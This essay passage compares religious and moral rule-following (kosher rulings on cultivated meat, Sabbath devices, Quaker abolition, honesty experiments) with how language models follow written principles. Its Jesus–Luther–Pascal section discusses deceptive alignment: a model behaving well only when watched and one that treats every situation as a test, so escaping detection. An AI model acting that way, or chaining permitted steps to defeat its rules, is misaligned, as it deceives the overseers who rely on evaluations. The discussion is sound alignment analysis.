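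The Orthodox Union's own advisers also disagreed about whether cultivated meat is meat. Asher Weiss thinks it is, because it looks like meat and has all its characteristics. He cites a Talmudic story about a rabbi who met lions and prayed. Two thighs fell from heaven, the lions ate one, and he took the other to the study hall, where the sages ruled it kosher. Nobody suggested that it wasn't meat, even though it had not come from an animal. Hershel Schachter puts cultivated meat in the same class as chicken, which the Bible permits eating with milk but the rabbis forbade because it resembles meat. The Union took the strictest view and treats cultivated meat as meat under biblical law.

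Again there is more agreement on practice. Nevins admitted that one could argue for calling the product pareve, but he told people to treat it as meat, partly to avoid confusion. Lau worried that people who put cheese on cultivated beef would absent-mindedly put it on ordinary beef. Gross reports that Lau therefore ruled out dairy if the product looks like meat and the company sells it as meat. The extract that Barmash and colleagues translate seems stricter, ruling out dairy even if the company sells the product as vegetarian. The main exception is a 2022 position paper signed by two Israeli rabbis, one from the rabbinical organization Tzohar. It allows people to eat some cultivated meat with dairy, according to *Kosher cheeseburgers?* (Greenwood, 2022).

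Rabbis disagree, however, about whether Aleph's steak is kosher. This may be because nobody has a custom of eating or avoiding cultivated meat yet. With electricity, rabbis who could not agree on an argument could still rely on what people already did.

Authorities also apply the concern about appearances unevenly. Religion News Service's *Is cultured meat the kosher way to go?* (2023) points out that shops already sell kosher beef that tastes like bacon, which ought to be just as misleading. According to JTA's *Orthodox Union certifies Israeli brand of lab-grown meat as kosher*, Genack's organization certifies plant-based burgers but declined to certify a plant-based pork, and he cited consumers' "sensitivities" as the reason. The refusal resembles that of a vegetarian who finds cultivated meat repellent even though her original objection no longer applies.

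### Elevators, wires and the purpose of a rule

Some observant Jews live in buildings with a Sabbath elevator, which automatically stops at every floor so that nobody has to press a button. The motor still draws more current when it carries a passenger up. Broyde and Jachter list this among the cases that depend on whether one may increase a current that is already flowing. Most authorities agree with Auerbach that doing so is permitted.

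One of the 39 categories is moving things between a private place and a public one. The rabbis extended the ban to shared spaces that are not fully public, such as courtyards and many streets, and an eruv lifts that extension. To make one, the community encloses the area, often with wire strung between poles, which counts legally as a row of doorways. The residents also share some food, as if they were one household. Parents inside the boundary can then push a stroller to synagogue.

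Critics argue that both devices evade the purpose of the law, since the passenger still reaches the ninth floor as she would on a weekday, and a wire that most people never notice doesn't change the street. This complaint has support within the tradition. Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, argued that someone who spends the Sabbath weighing produce and hauling barrels has disobeyed the command to rest, even if he has done none of the 39 kinds of work.

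Defenders reply that the purpose is to follow the law's terms. If God wrote the law, God knew where its limits were, and a person who adds her own is correcting God. This argument is strongest for the eruv, because the rabbis who banned carrying in shared spaces also wrote the rules for lifting the ban. Using an eruv is therefore no more an evasion than using a permit. The argument is weaker for the elevator, which no ancient authority considered. But the Sabbath is supposed to bring people together as well as give them rest, and an elevator may be the only way an old woman on the ninth floor can get to synagogue.

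The purpose of a rule can be as hard to identify as the meaning of a word. Someone who thinks the Sabbath is for relaxing could drive to the beach in good conscience. In the 1970s Rabbi Zalman Schachter-Shalomi proposed "eco-kosher" rules, which would judge food by its effect on the environment. Religion News Service concludes that ordinary beef fails this test and that cultured meat would be a good way to comply, with or without cheese. Caring about the environment is reasonable, but this test would allow meat with cheese, which the written rules forbid, and rule out ordinary beef even when it is kosher under those rules.

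The written rules also contain some protection against abuse. Opening a refrigerator lets in warm air and makes the motor start sooner. Auerbach allowed this because the effect is indirect and unintended. Yaakov Breisch objected that people cannot make a regular practice of causing forbidden acts indirectly. Auerbach answered that this limit applies only to someone who wants the forbidden result. On either view, a person who sets out to cause forbidden acts indirectly every week breaks the law, even though each act might be allowed on its own. Developers who give a language model written rules would probably want a similar protection, because a model can follow the wording of each rule and still combine permitted steps into something the developers meant to prevent.

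### Jesus, Luther and Pascal

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger uses an analogy, which he credits to the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris, to distinguish three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training. He imagines the Christian God looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible asks, so he studies it closely and ignores what the Church tells him. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible to the letter because he fears hell. (The historical Pascal was devout, but Hubinger is borrowing his argument that believing is the safer bet.) Hubinger calls the corresponding models internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned.

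Hubinger thinks a Jesus is unlikely, because training would have to perfect the model's own values before the model learned much about its training. A Luther is easier to produce, because training only has to direct the model towards its own understanding of what the developers want. But training can direct the model towards the wrong thing. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows whatever it sees first, which is usually its mother but may be a farmer. A model might learn to obey a document or a particular person, and no one would notice until that conflicted with what the developers want.

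Rabbis who rule on electricity and cultivated meat are most like Luther. Lau spent two months studying the company's methods and the relevant texts to find out what the law required, rather than asking himself whether cultivated beef seemed holy. But Auerbach deferred to the community even after he had studied the texts and concluded that they allowed people to use a fan, whereas Luther followed his own reading when it conflicted with the Church's. So even a person who sincerely wants to follow the law must decide whether to look for it in the text or in how faithful people have understood it.

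None of this shows why a particular person keeps the Sabbath. Suppose three neighbors leave their lights off on Friday night, one because she loves the day of rest, another because he believes the law requires it, and the third because he is afraid of punishment. A visitor who saw their dark apartments could not tell which motive each neighbor had. Reading their arguments about the law would not help much, because the frightened neighbor has good reason to study it carefully and to choose the stricter view when in doubt.

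Watching people when they think they are alone would expose someone who behaves well only for fear of gossip, but not someone who does so for fear of God, because he believes that God is always watching. Similarly, a test designed to look unobserved can expose a language model that behaves well only under observation, but not one that treats every situation as a possible test.

### Who corrects a mistaken reading

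Jewish law has survived even though many Jews do not keep it. *תזכיר חוק איסור הונאה בכשרות* (Finkelstein and Goldberg, 2025), an opinion on a bill about kosher supervision, cites 2024 figures that 68% of Israeli Jews say they keep kosher to some degree and 45% say they always do. A Jew who eats a cheeseburger does not change what the law forbids, and his children can still learn the rule from a teacher or a book. If people had to infer the law from how Jews behave on average, it would probably have changed much faster.

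Mostly, other people who know the texts keep the interpretation steady. They publish objections, vote in committees and decide which products to certify. Their corrections can be gentle. Some authorities allowed people to switch on lights on festivals, when Jews may light a flame from an existing one but not start a new one. One argument was that the fire was already in the wires. Ovadia Yosef, a prominent Israeli rabbi, thought most authorities disagreed, but he advised telling people who followed the lenient view mildly that the majority is stricter, rather than strongly rebuking them.

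Certifiers have more direct power, because observant customers rely on them. The Orthodox Union's experts watched the Israeli company SuperMeat take cells from fertilized chicken eggs, and approved the cell line because the cells were taken before any blood appeared in the eggs. Using such cells avoids the ban on flesh from a living animal without requiring slaughter. Food Industry Executive's *Orthodox Union* (2023) reports that the approval began a review of the whole production process. JTA reported that the Union had certified the chicken as meat, but Genack said in 2024 that the Union had not yet decided whether it was meat or pareve.

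These institutions don't always agree on who has the authority to correct whom. Zivotofsky and Kenigsberg want the rabbinic authorities to reach a consensus on cultivated meat, because they think the decision is too important for one person. But The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Chief Rabbinate Council disputes Tzohar kashrut certification approval* reports that in July 2026 the council challenged Tzohar's permission to certify food within hours of Tzohar receiving it. Institutions can also preserve a mistake. If Auerbach was right, observant Jews have been avoiding fans for a century because of bad arguments. But his dissent remained in print, and the kibbutz rabbi could use it when the chickens were dying.

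A rabbi's misreading therefore has to get past colleagues who learned from other teachers and have no stake in his conclusion. A language model that misreads its written principles may repeat the mistake in millions of conversations, and another copy of the same model, asked to check its work, may only confirm the error. Developers can bring in people or differently trained models as critics, but they have to arrange this deliberately, whereas rabbis inherited a community of critics.

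## Human equality and the abolition of slavery

Rabbis can correct a colleague who misreads the law, but not a mistake that nearly all of them share. In 1688 most of the Quakers who governed Pennsylvania accepted slavery. Quakers, or Friends, belong to a Christian movement that began in England around 1650. They refuse to fight in wars and believe that God can guide anyone directly. Like other Christians, they taught the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. They took almost ninety more years to agree that nobody who followed this rule could own a slave.

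### From the Germantown protest to the ban

George Fox, the founder of Quakerism, visited Barbados in 1671, when thousands of Quakers lived there. The historian Katharine Gerbner writes in Friends Journal's *Slavery in the Quaker World* that all but four of them owned slaves. Fox preached that Christ had died for people of every color. He told masters to bring their slaves to worship, treat them mildly, and free them after a number of years (thirty, according to one letter-writer). *George Fox's Ambiguous Anti-slavery Legacy*, by J. William Frost, finds no sign that Fox ever questioned whether slavery was legitimate. William Penn, who founded Pennsylvania, bought and sold slaves.

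In 1688 four Dutch and German Quakers in Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote the first antislavery document in the colonies that became the United States. Empire and American Religion's *Germantown Protest* (2026) reprints it in modern spelling. They began with a case Europeans already agreed on. People crossing the Atlantic were terrified that strange ships might carry Turks who would sell them into slavery. The four men asked why it was any better for Christians to do this to Africans. They cited the golden rule and added that color makes no difference. They argued that someone who buys a stolen person is no better than the thief, and that masters who separate married couples and give the wives to other men cause adultery. They also argued that Pennsylvania, which allowed liberty of conscience, should allow liberty of the body. They asked what peaceful Quakers would do if their slaves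 rebelled, since the slaves had as much right to fight for freedom as their masters had to hold them.

None of the meetings that received the protest answered these arguments. Quakers make decisions in local monthly meetings, which report to quarterly meetings and, above those, to a yearly meeting that sets the rules. The monthly meeting thought the subject too weighty to meddle with. The quarterly meeting agreed, in a note that ExplorePAHistory reproduces, and passed it up. The Yearly Meeting declined to judge because the question affected so many other places. Its later decisions appear in Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *A Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony*, a history from 1843:

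| Year | What the Yearly Meeting decided |
|---|---|
| 1696 | Advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves |
| 1716 | Asked members to avoid buying newly imported slaves, but as "only caution and not censure" |
| 1730 | Told local meetings to admonish members who bought imported slaves |
| 1743 | Required regular reports on whether members were importing or buying slaves |
| 1758 | Excluded members who bought or sold slaves from business meetings, and sent visitors to persuade owners to free theirs |
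| 1774 | Made buying, selling or giving away slaves grounds for expulsion if the member would not put it right |
| 1776 | Told local meetings to expel members who refused to free their slaves |

Individual Quakers kept raising the subject of slavery in the early years. In the late 1690s Robert Piles, who was wondering whether to buy a slave, dreamed that he could not climb a ladder to heaven while carrying a black pot. But wealthy men, most of them with large trading interests, controlled Quaker printing in Philadelphia. In 1701 they reprinted Fox's Barbados sermon, which recommended freeing slaves eventually but did not condemn anyone who kept them. Frost thinks they wanted to quiet the abolitionists. George Gray, a Quaker minister with a plantation in Barbados, defended slaveholding in writing. He thought that freeing slaves might deliver them into a worse bondage, to sin, and in his will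 he divided his own slaves among his three sons.

In 1742 John Woolman's employer asked him to write a bill of sale for a Black woman. Woolman wrote it, but it distressed him so much that he told the seller and the buyer that keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. According to Mark Kaharas's *1754*, Woolman drafted an essay on slavery in 1746 and published it in 1754. That year the Quakers' Yearly Meeting also sent its members a letter against slavery. The essay and the letter both relied mainly on the golden rule. The letter asked Quakers to imagine themselves in the captives' place. It also warned that anyone who bought a slave, even one born in America, encouraged traders to import more, and so helped sustain the wars and kidnappings that supplied them.

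War had reached the Pennsylvania frontier by the time of the 1758 decision. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) recounts that the Quakers had given up control of the colony's government two years earlier. The Yearly Meeting noted that many other colonists had been captured, while no Quakers were known to have been. It urged members to show thankfulness and follow the golden rule by freeing their slaves. In 1776 it again cited the golden rule as a reason to free slaves, along with the belief that Christ had died for everyone, which Fox had given as a reason to take slaves to worship.

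Committees visited slaveholders, often repeatedly, and most owners gave in. Philadelphia's monthly meeting expelled seven members in 1778 and one in 1779, and by 1783 none of its members owned slaves. Some Quakers also paid for past labor. A man named Caesar had worked as a slave for just over ten years after turning 21. In 1779 a committee deducted one year for the cost of nursing him through smallpox and awarded him £5 for each of the other nine, which his late master's heirs agreed to pay.

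### The Declaration of Independence

In July 1776 the American colonies declared independence on the grounds that all men are created equal and have an unalienable right to liberty. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration, owned slaves, and so did many of the men who signed it.

Six months later, eight Black men asked the Massachusetts legislature to free the people still in slavery there. One of them, Prince Hall, had been a slave. The Massachusetts Historical Society lists four of the men as free but cannot determine the status of the others. In Hall's *Petition for Freedom to the Massachusetts Council and the House of Representatives*, they claim a natural and unalienable right to freedom "in Common with all other men".

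Their campaign was older than the Declaration. PBS's *Petition 1/13/1777* counts five petitions from Black people in Massachusetts in 1773 and 1774. Library of America (2020) points out that the opening and ending of the 1777 text repeat one of these almost word for word. The new middle section borrows the phrase about unalienable rights from the Declaration and compares the petitioners' cause with the colonists' struggle against Britain. The petitioners already believed that they ought to be free, but now they could quote a principle that the legislators had gone to war for. Slavery in Massachusetts ended in 1783, when the state's highest court interpreted the 1780 constitution as guaranteeing liberty to all men.

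Benjamin Banneker, a free Black astronomer, used the Declaration more directly against its author, Thomas Jefferson. In a 1791 letter to Jefferson, he quoted its words about equality and accused him of keeping people in slavery by fraud and violence.

### The biblical case for slavery

Defenders of slavery read the same Bible as the Quakers. Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist pastor in Virginia, argued in *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery* (1841) that God had approved of slavery in the time of Abraham and had written it into the law of ancient Israel, and that Jesus had recognized it as legal. In a 2006 book on the subject, which George McKenna reviewed in *The Blue, the Gray, and the Bible* (First Things), the historian Mark Noll cites eight passages that slavery's supporters used, including Paul's instruction to servants to obey their masters.

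Abolitionists cited the golden rule and a law in Exodus that set death as the punishment for kidnapping and selling a person. Both needed some explanation to count against slavery as a whole. Noll thought this put abolitionists at a disadvantage, because most American Protestants believed that anyone could understand the Bible just by reading it. According to Christianity Today, he later changed his mind about which side had the stronger arguments.

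Slavery's defenders also had an answer to the golden rule. They said it can't require us to give other people whatever we would want in their position, because then a rich man would have to hand his estate to any poor neighbor who wanted it. This is a reasonable objection to a careless version of the rule, but it does little to defend slavery. The neighbor wants something that belongs to the rich man, whereas the slave wants only the freedom that the master would consider his own by right. Abolitionists also had a good reply to the verses about obedient servants. They pointed out that the Bible tells subjects to obey their rulers too, and Americans had not concluded that tyranny was just or that they had to put up with a king.

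Noll begins *Battle for the Bible* (2006) with an 1845 debate in Cincinnati, in which two theologians argued about slavery for eight hours a day over four days. Even Nathan Rice, who argued against the abolitionist, thought the Bible pointed toward slavery's eventual, voluntary end.

The proslavery reading counts against the idea that a learned ideal will reliably generalize well. Stringfellow knew the golden rule as well as Woolman did, and there is little reason to think that all the ministers who agreed with him were pretending. People who understand a principle can evidently still disagree a good deal about what it requires, even in a case that now seems easy.

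But some groups of Bible readers were more divided over slavery than others. The Patheos blog post *Slavery and ‘the question of how to interpret the Bible’* criticizes Noll for noting that Black Christians had got the question right and then saying little more about them. If the text had really been so hard to interpret, Black churches should have been divided about it too.

### What settled the question

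The argument against slavery was not enough by itself to change the Yearly Meeting's decision. The Germantown Quakers had already made most of the case in 1688, and the Yearly Meeting was still relying on the golden rule when it reversed its decision in 1776. Later Quakers may not have got the argument from Germantown. When the Yearly Meeting prepared its history in 1843, it could not find the Germantown protest and feared it was lost.

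Economic interest explains much of the delay. Traders and slaveholders had great influence in the Yearly Meeting around 1700, and Pennsylvania traded profitably with Barbados. Frost also thinks that Fox would have doomed Quakerism in the West Indies and the American South if he had called for abolition. But economic interest does not explain why owners later gave up valuable slaves, or why a dead man's heirs agreed to pay Caesar for work he had done before they inherited anything. The Yearly Meeting's discipline probably explains these decisions better. A member who kept his slaves faced repeated visits, lost his standing, and after 1776 could lose his membership. Quakers were also used to making sacrifices for their principles. The minutes in American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery* record that the same 1776 meeting forbade members to hold public office or to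 pay fines in place of military service.

It is harder to judge how much the testimony of enslaved people mattered. In the Yearly Meeting's minutes, white Quakers mainly discuss what God requires of masters. In Massachusetts, Black petitioners spoke for themselves and slavery ended within a decade, though their petitions may not have influenced the judges. Enslaved people had an advantage in the debate because they knew what slavery was like. Quakers who applied the golden rule had to guess, and a master like Gray could guess that his slaves were better off with him. Testimony can correct such a guess only if the master is willing to listen.

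The Civil War ended slavery in the United States as a whole. About 620,000 servicemen died in it, and a constitutional amendment then abolished slavery, but most Northerners had not entered the war for that purpose. Noll credits the Union generals Grant and Sherman, rather than theologians, with settling what the Bible meant about slavery. National abolition is therefore poor evidence that people follow an ideal to its conclusion. The Quakers are better evidence because they changed their own rules without a war.

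### Concept and conception

In The New York Review of Books in 1972, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a distinction that helps in judging whether abolition was faithful to what the founders had taught. Suppose a father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he has never thought about. If a child later convinces him that something he considered fair is unfair, he will say his instruction covered it all along. Dworkin says this father appeals to the concept of fairness. The father's own theory of what makes an act unfair is his conception of it. He could have taught the children his conception instead, by listing his verdicts on controversial cases or telling them to follow Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics. His own views would then have settled what the instruction meant.

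Dworkin was writing about the US Constitution, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. The death penalty was standard when that clause was adopted. He argued that if the framers meant to ban whatever is cruel, their acceptance of the death penalty does not show that it is constitutional, and judges have to work out for themselves whether it is cruel. Judges still can't decide however they like, because some conceptions of cruelty are better than others and they may choose a bad one.

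The same disagreement arose over the Declaration. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney argued that the signers could not have meant to include Black people, because their conduct would then have contradicted their words. In a speech that year, Abraham Lincoln replied that they had meant to set a standard for a free society to keep working toward. Taney read the Declaration as stating the signers' conception of equality, while Lincoln read it as an appeal to the concept. Taney's argument is weak, because people often contradict their own principles, like the professors who condemned eating meat and still ate it. But Lincoln may have been too generous to the signers, some of whom had probably never asked themselves what the words implied.

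According to Dworkin, people share a concept when they agree on many standard cases and use them to test disputed ones. The Germantown Quakers argued this way. Everyone they knew thought it wrong for Turks to enslave Europeans, so anyone who defended slavery in Pennsylvania had to explain what made it different. In Barbados the usual answer was that Africans were not Christians. Gerbner describes how this answer changed when some Africans joined the church. Charles Cuffee, a free Black man baptized in 1677, brought two children for baptism in 1689. As a free Christian, he could have voted if he had owned enough land. Lawmakers soon limited the vote to men who were white as well as Christian, and a 1709 law defined "white" to exclude anyone with African ancestry. They changed the criterion when it no longer served their interests, as the girl changes her mind about what "take" means when she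 wants the album.

Under Dworkin's distinction, the first of the three standards, what the teacher intended, can be read in two ways. If Fox was teaching his own conception of Christian duty, abolition went well beyond it, since he had told masters only to be kind and to free their slaves eventually. If he was appealing to the concept of Christian duty, abolition could be what he had asked for. Frost notes that Fox believed people could grow in insight, which supports the second reading, but nobody can know whether Woolman would have convinced him.

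The abolitionists were faithful to the golden rule as they understood it. So was Gray, if he honestly believed that freedom would harm his slaves. People on both sides can therefore meet this standard, and it excludes only those who, like the Barbados lawmakers, seem to have adjusted their principles to suit their interests.

Abolition does surprisingly badly if we judge it by whether it served the functions of the ideals behind it. If belief in the equality of souls spread because it sent missionaries out to win converts, Quaker opposition to slavery worked against that function. Frost writes that this opposition eventually destroyed Quakerism in the West Indies and much of the South. The Declaration's immediate function was to justify independence and hold the colonies together, and a serious attempt to free the slaves in 1776 might have driven some colonies out. Hardly anyone today would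 conclude that the abolitionists should have stopped. People can have good reasons not to care whether a value still does what made it spread, as parents do when they love an adopted child.

A developer who trains a language model to be fair faces the same choice between teaching the concept of fairness and teaching a particular conception of it. A model that learns the concept could identify an injustice that its developers have overlooked, and might conclude that they are committing it. Teaching it only the developers' conception would make it easier to predict, but it would repeat their mistakes. A model trained in 1716 to follow the conception held by Philadelphia's leading Quakers would have advised caution about buying slaves and censured nobody for owning them.

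### Whether equality was an accident

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that they have equal standing before him, played a large role in ending slavery. They therefore don't think abolition shows that intelligent beings who think about morality for long enough will come to care about everyone. Universalism may have spread because it obliged Christians to convert foreigners. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that people would have arrived at equality by some other path, but they see little sign of it in history. They also say that nobody yet knows whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a universalist religion.

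Yudkowsky and Soares think this history also depended on a particular kind of brain. Someone who sees a rock land on another person's toe may wince. They suggest that our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, and that imagining another person's pain made them feel some of it themselves. An AI doesn't have a nervous system like ours, so it has to learn about people by observing them. A species with different brains would have reacted differently to each event in our history and ended up with different values. They conclude that developers can't raise an AI like a child and expect it to become a good citizen.

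The Quaker record supports the view that empathy is important. Woolman's distress at writing a bill of sale came before his essay, and the 1754 letter asked readers to imagine themselves as captives. The golden rule depends on people wanting roughly the same things. A being with very different wants could treat others as it would like to be treated and still do them great harm.

The claim about Christianity is less convincing. Confucius taught a version of the golden rule about five centuries before Jesus. In an early Buddhist discourse, the *Vanijja Sutta*, the Buddha tells lay followers not to trade in living beings, which commentators have taken to mean people. Aristotle, who defended slavery, reports in the *Politics* that some of his contemporaries thought it contrary to nature and unjust because it rested on force. So people in several traditions arrived at parts of the argument without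 Christianity. None of these ideas ended slavery in the societies that produced them, but neither did Christianity for most of its history. The ideas behind abolition seem to have been fairly common, but movements strong enough to achieve it were rare. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there are surely other routes to universal concern. Their argument requires only that such routes be uncommon, which evidence from one planet cannot rule out.

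Scott Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that there is a general pressure toward good values. He imagines octopuses that have invented modern AI. They would have needed computers, factories and a world economy, and therefore cooperation on an enormous scale, which he expects would have given them fairly human values. The Atlantic slave trade is an awkward case for his argument, because merchants, sailors and planters on several continents cooperated very effectively to run it. A group can cooperate on a large scale while excluding the people it exploits. Viteri admits that he has not yet shown that large-scale cooperation and human values go together. He also expects the pressure to come too late for AI, which could become powerful enough to destroy people before it becomes wise.

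### Whether a model has to repeat the history

A ten-year-old today can learn in one afternoon that slavery is wrong, without repeating the ninety years of debate that Quakers went through. A language model trained on modern text also starts with the results of this history, including the arguments, the petitions and the fact that nearly everyone now condemns slavery. The cultural part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore matters less for such a model than for an AI that had to discover morality by itself.

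The part about brains is harder to answer. The ten-year-old can picture losing her own parents and probably minds when other people suffer, but a model can learn to predict what she would say without minding anything. Steven Byrnes made a similar objection to Viteri. He said that a chess program raised in a loving family, and able to wander around the house looking for a chessboard, would grow up to be good at chess. Children learn from a family partly because they already want to play and join in. A programmer would have to supply something comparable, perhaps including the inborn social rewards that Byrnes thinks people have. Viteri replied that a light touch might be enough, such as shaping how the model interacts with its surroundings. Wheaton would add that fine-tuning does not need to recreate a childhood if it can attach the model's behavior directly to a concept it already has.

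Modern text also helps less with moral questions that people have not yet settled. Experimenters could find out how much help a model needs by training it only on text written before 1688 and then asking it about slavery. If it defended slavery until someone showed it the Germantown argument, and then changed its answer on related cases that the argument did not mention, it would have extended a concept beyond what most of the people who wrote its training text believed. Experimenters would still have to put it in charge of a simulated plantation to see whether the new answer affected its actions.

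## Trainee ministers, doctors and bankers under test

John Woolman wrote the bill of sale for his employer even though he believed slavery was wrong. There are three possible explanations when people fail to act on an ideal. They may never have held it, even if they said they did. They may hold it but not think of it at the time, or not notice that it applies. Or something else may outweigh it, such as an employer's wishes or, for some of the ethics professors who condemned eating meat, the pleasure of eating it. Woolman's distress suggests he did hold the ideal and had it in mind.

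The ideals that people learn with a vocation are useful for studying such failures. Students of theology or medicine usually learn what the vocation involves before they choose it, so they probably have the concept before the commitment. Experimenters can also randomly assign people to different circumstances. About the same share of each group should then hold the ideal, so if one group behaves much worse, the circumstances are probably the cause.

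### Seminary students and the man in the alley

Darley and Batson ran the best-known experiment of this kind in December 1970 and reported it in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). They told students at Princeton Theological Seminary that the study was about the careers of seminary students. Each student read a short passage and prepared to give a talk on it. Some read the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a religious outsider stops and looks after him. The others read about jobs that might suit seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to the building next door to record the talk. He told some that they were already late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare.

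On the way, each student passed through an alley where a man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. He was working for the researchers, and he coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. Students counted as helping if they stopped for him or told someone in the next building about him. Sixteen of the 40 students in the analysis did one or the other. (The group sizes below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.)

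| Students | Number | Helped |
|---|---|---|
| With time to spare | 8 | 63% |
| Going straight over | 22 | 45% |
| Already late | 10 | 10% |
| Speaking on the Good Samaritan | 19 | 53% |
| Speaking on careers | 21 | 29% |

On several occasions, a student who was about to speak on the parable stepped over the man to get past.

Darley and Batson concluded that being in a hurry made students less likely to help and that thinking about the parable made no difference. They had predicted both results. They did not expect pious thoughts to help, because the officials in the parable presumably had religion on their minds too. But 10 of the 19 students who were going to speak on the parable helped (53%), compared with 6 of the 21 others (29%). The difference was not statistically significant, but in such a small experiment that is poor evidence that there was no effect. The 95% confidence interval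 for the difference runs from roughly 6 percentage points less helping to 54 points more. Even if the parable raised helping from 29% to 53%, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about a third of the time.

The researchers also scored how much each student helped, from 0 for not noticing the man to 5 for refusing to leave him. Among students with time to spare, those who had read the parable averaged 3.8 and the others 1.7. Among those who were late, the averages were 1.0 and 0.5. The scores are weak evidence that the parable makes people more helpful when they have time to think about it, because the comparison among students with time to spare is between five students and three. The evidence that hurry reduced helping is stronger, although it too depends heavily on a few people. One of the ten late students helped, compared with five of the eight who had time to spare.

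Interviews afterwards gave some idea of why the late students kept going. Almost all of them mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but some said they had not realised this when they were near him. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had noticed he might need help and decided not to stop. Darley and Batson think these students were torn between helping the man and helping the experimenter, because they were late for an appointment with someone who was depending on them. These accounts may be too kind to the students, who would probably find it easier to say they had missed the man's need than to admit they had ignored it.

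Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would stop. But among the 16 who helped, those with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to persist after the man had assured them he was fine. Some would not leave until he had asked them several times, and he grew panicky that the next student would arrive. Their plans included taking him for coffee and telling him about the strength to be found in Christ. These students wanted to help, but they had decided what he needed and did not change their minds when he told them otherwise.

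### Medical students and the oath

If people sometimes fail to live up to an ideal because they are not thinking of it, reminding them of it should help. *Professional norms and physician behavior* (Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter, 2014) tested this online with 132 medical students in Munich. All the students first answered 28 questions about their background and career plans. For 37 of them, chosen at random, the survey ended with a modern version of the Hippocratic Oath and a question about how important it should be for doctors today. Doctors who take this oath promise to make the patient's health and life their first consideration. German doctors no longer have to swear it, so the students were reading a norm of their future profession, not necessarily a promise they had made or would have to make.

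The students then played 12 games with tokens worth half a euro each. In each game, the student chose how many units of a good to provide, from 0 to 10. The choice affected the student, a receiver and, in some games, three payers. If the student provided x units, they ended up with:

- Student: 15 + ax
- Receiver: 5 + bx
- Each payer: 15 − cx

The researchers changed a, b and c from game to game. In the first four games, every unit cost the student one token (a = −1) and the payers nothing, while the receiver gained between half a token and 2 tokens per unit. Students who had not seen the oath provided 33% of the maximum on average, and those who had seen it provided 48%. The difference cost the second group about 1.6 tokens, or 80 cents, if the software picked that game for payment.

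The oath also made students less concerned about waste. When each token they gave up was worth two to the receiver, students who had seen the oath gave 25% more than the others. When each was worth only half a token, they gave 81% more, giving up about two extra tokens so that the receiver could have one.

In the other eight games, the payers bore the cost. Students who had seen the oath provided about 25% more on average, so the payers lost more. In one of these games, each unit earned the student 1 token and the receiver 0.3, and cost each of the three payers 1. Students who had seen the oath provided 6.1 units, and the others provided 4.1. The extra units earned the student about 1.9 tokens and the receiver about 0.6, and cost the payers 5.8 in total.

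That result makes the students' motives harder to judge. In the first four games, seeing the oath made students more generous with their own money. In the game just described, it led them to choose an option that also made them richer. In the last two games, where the student gained nothing and the payers still paid, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Perhaps some students used the oath as an excuse to do what paid them well. Kesternich and colleagues suggest instead that the oath's effect wore off over the session. The tenth game gives their explanation some support, because the student did profit there and the difference was still not significant.

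The receiver was another student, Amnesty International or a children's hospice in Munich. The oath is about patients, so it gives a doctor no particular reason to be generous to a fellow student. In the first four games, seeing the oath raised provision by an estimated one unit when the receiver was another student and by about three when it was the hospice. These groups were small, and the difference is only marginally significant. It is still a sign that some students applied the oath to the people it is meant for, rather than just responding to a general hint to be nice.

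How faithful the students were to the oath depends on the standard. They gave more to the receiver, as the oath seems to require when the receiver cares for patients. If the function of medical ethics is to stop doctors exploiting patients who cannot judge their treatment, the oath served that function in the first four games. But somebody has to pay for treatment, and the oath does not mention cost. The World Medical Association admits in its ethics manual that the Hippocratic tradition offers little guidance on doctors' duties to society. Developers who train a language model to put its user first may face a similar problem when what the user wants leaves other people worse off.

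### Bank employees and coin tosses

Thinking about a profession may also make people behave worse. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. About half answered seven questions about their job, such as which bank they worked for. The others answered questions unrelated to their job, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew beforehand whether heads or tails would win. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but they were paid only if they reported at least as many wins as someone drawn at random from an earlier trial.

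Nobody watched the tosses, so the researchers could not tell whether any particular person had cheated. Someone who reports eight wins may just be lucky, since a fair coin produces eight or more wins in about 5% of such runs. A large group, however, should win close to half of its tosses. The 61 employees who had answered questions about their job reported winning 58.2% of theirs. The share of losing tosses that they reported as wins can be estimated as follows:

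1. Sixty-one people made 610 tosses, so they should have won about 305 and lost about 305.
2. They reported about 355 wins, which is 50 too many.
3. If nobody reported a win as a loss, they turned about 50 of their 305 losses into wins, or 16%.

The 95% confidence interval for reported wins was 53% to 63%, so the true rate of misreporting could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 26%. That rate is a share of tosses. Cohn and colleagues separately estimated the share of employees who had cheated at about 26%, many of them only a little.

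The 67 employees who had not been thinking about work reported 51.6% wins, close enough to half that they may all have been honest. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking weakens people's honesty. Questions about banks did not make students cheat more, so merely thinking about money was probably not the cause. The questions about work did not change how honest a separate group of bank employees expected their colleagues to be. But employees in the main experiment who had answered those questions agreed more strongly that financial success determines social status, and people who agreed with this tended to report more wins.

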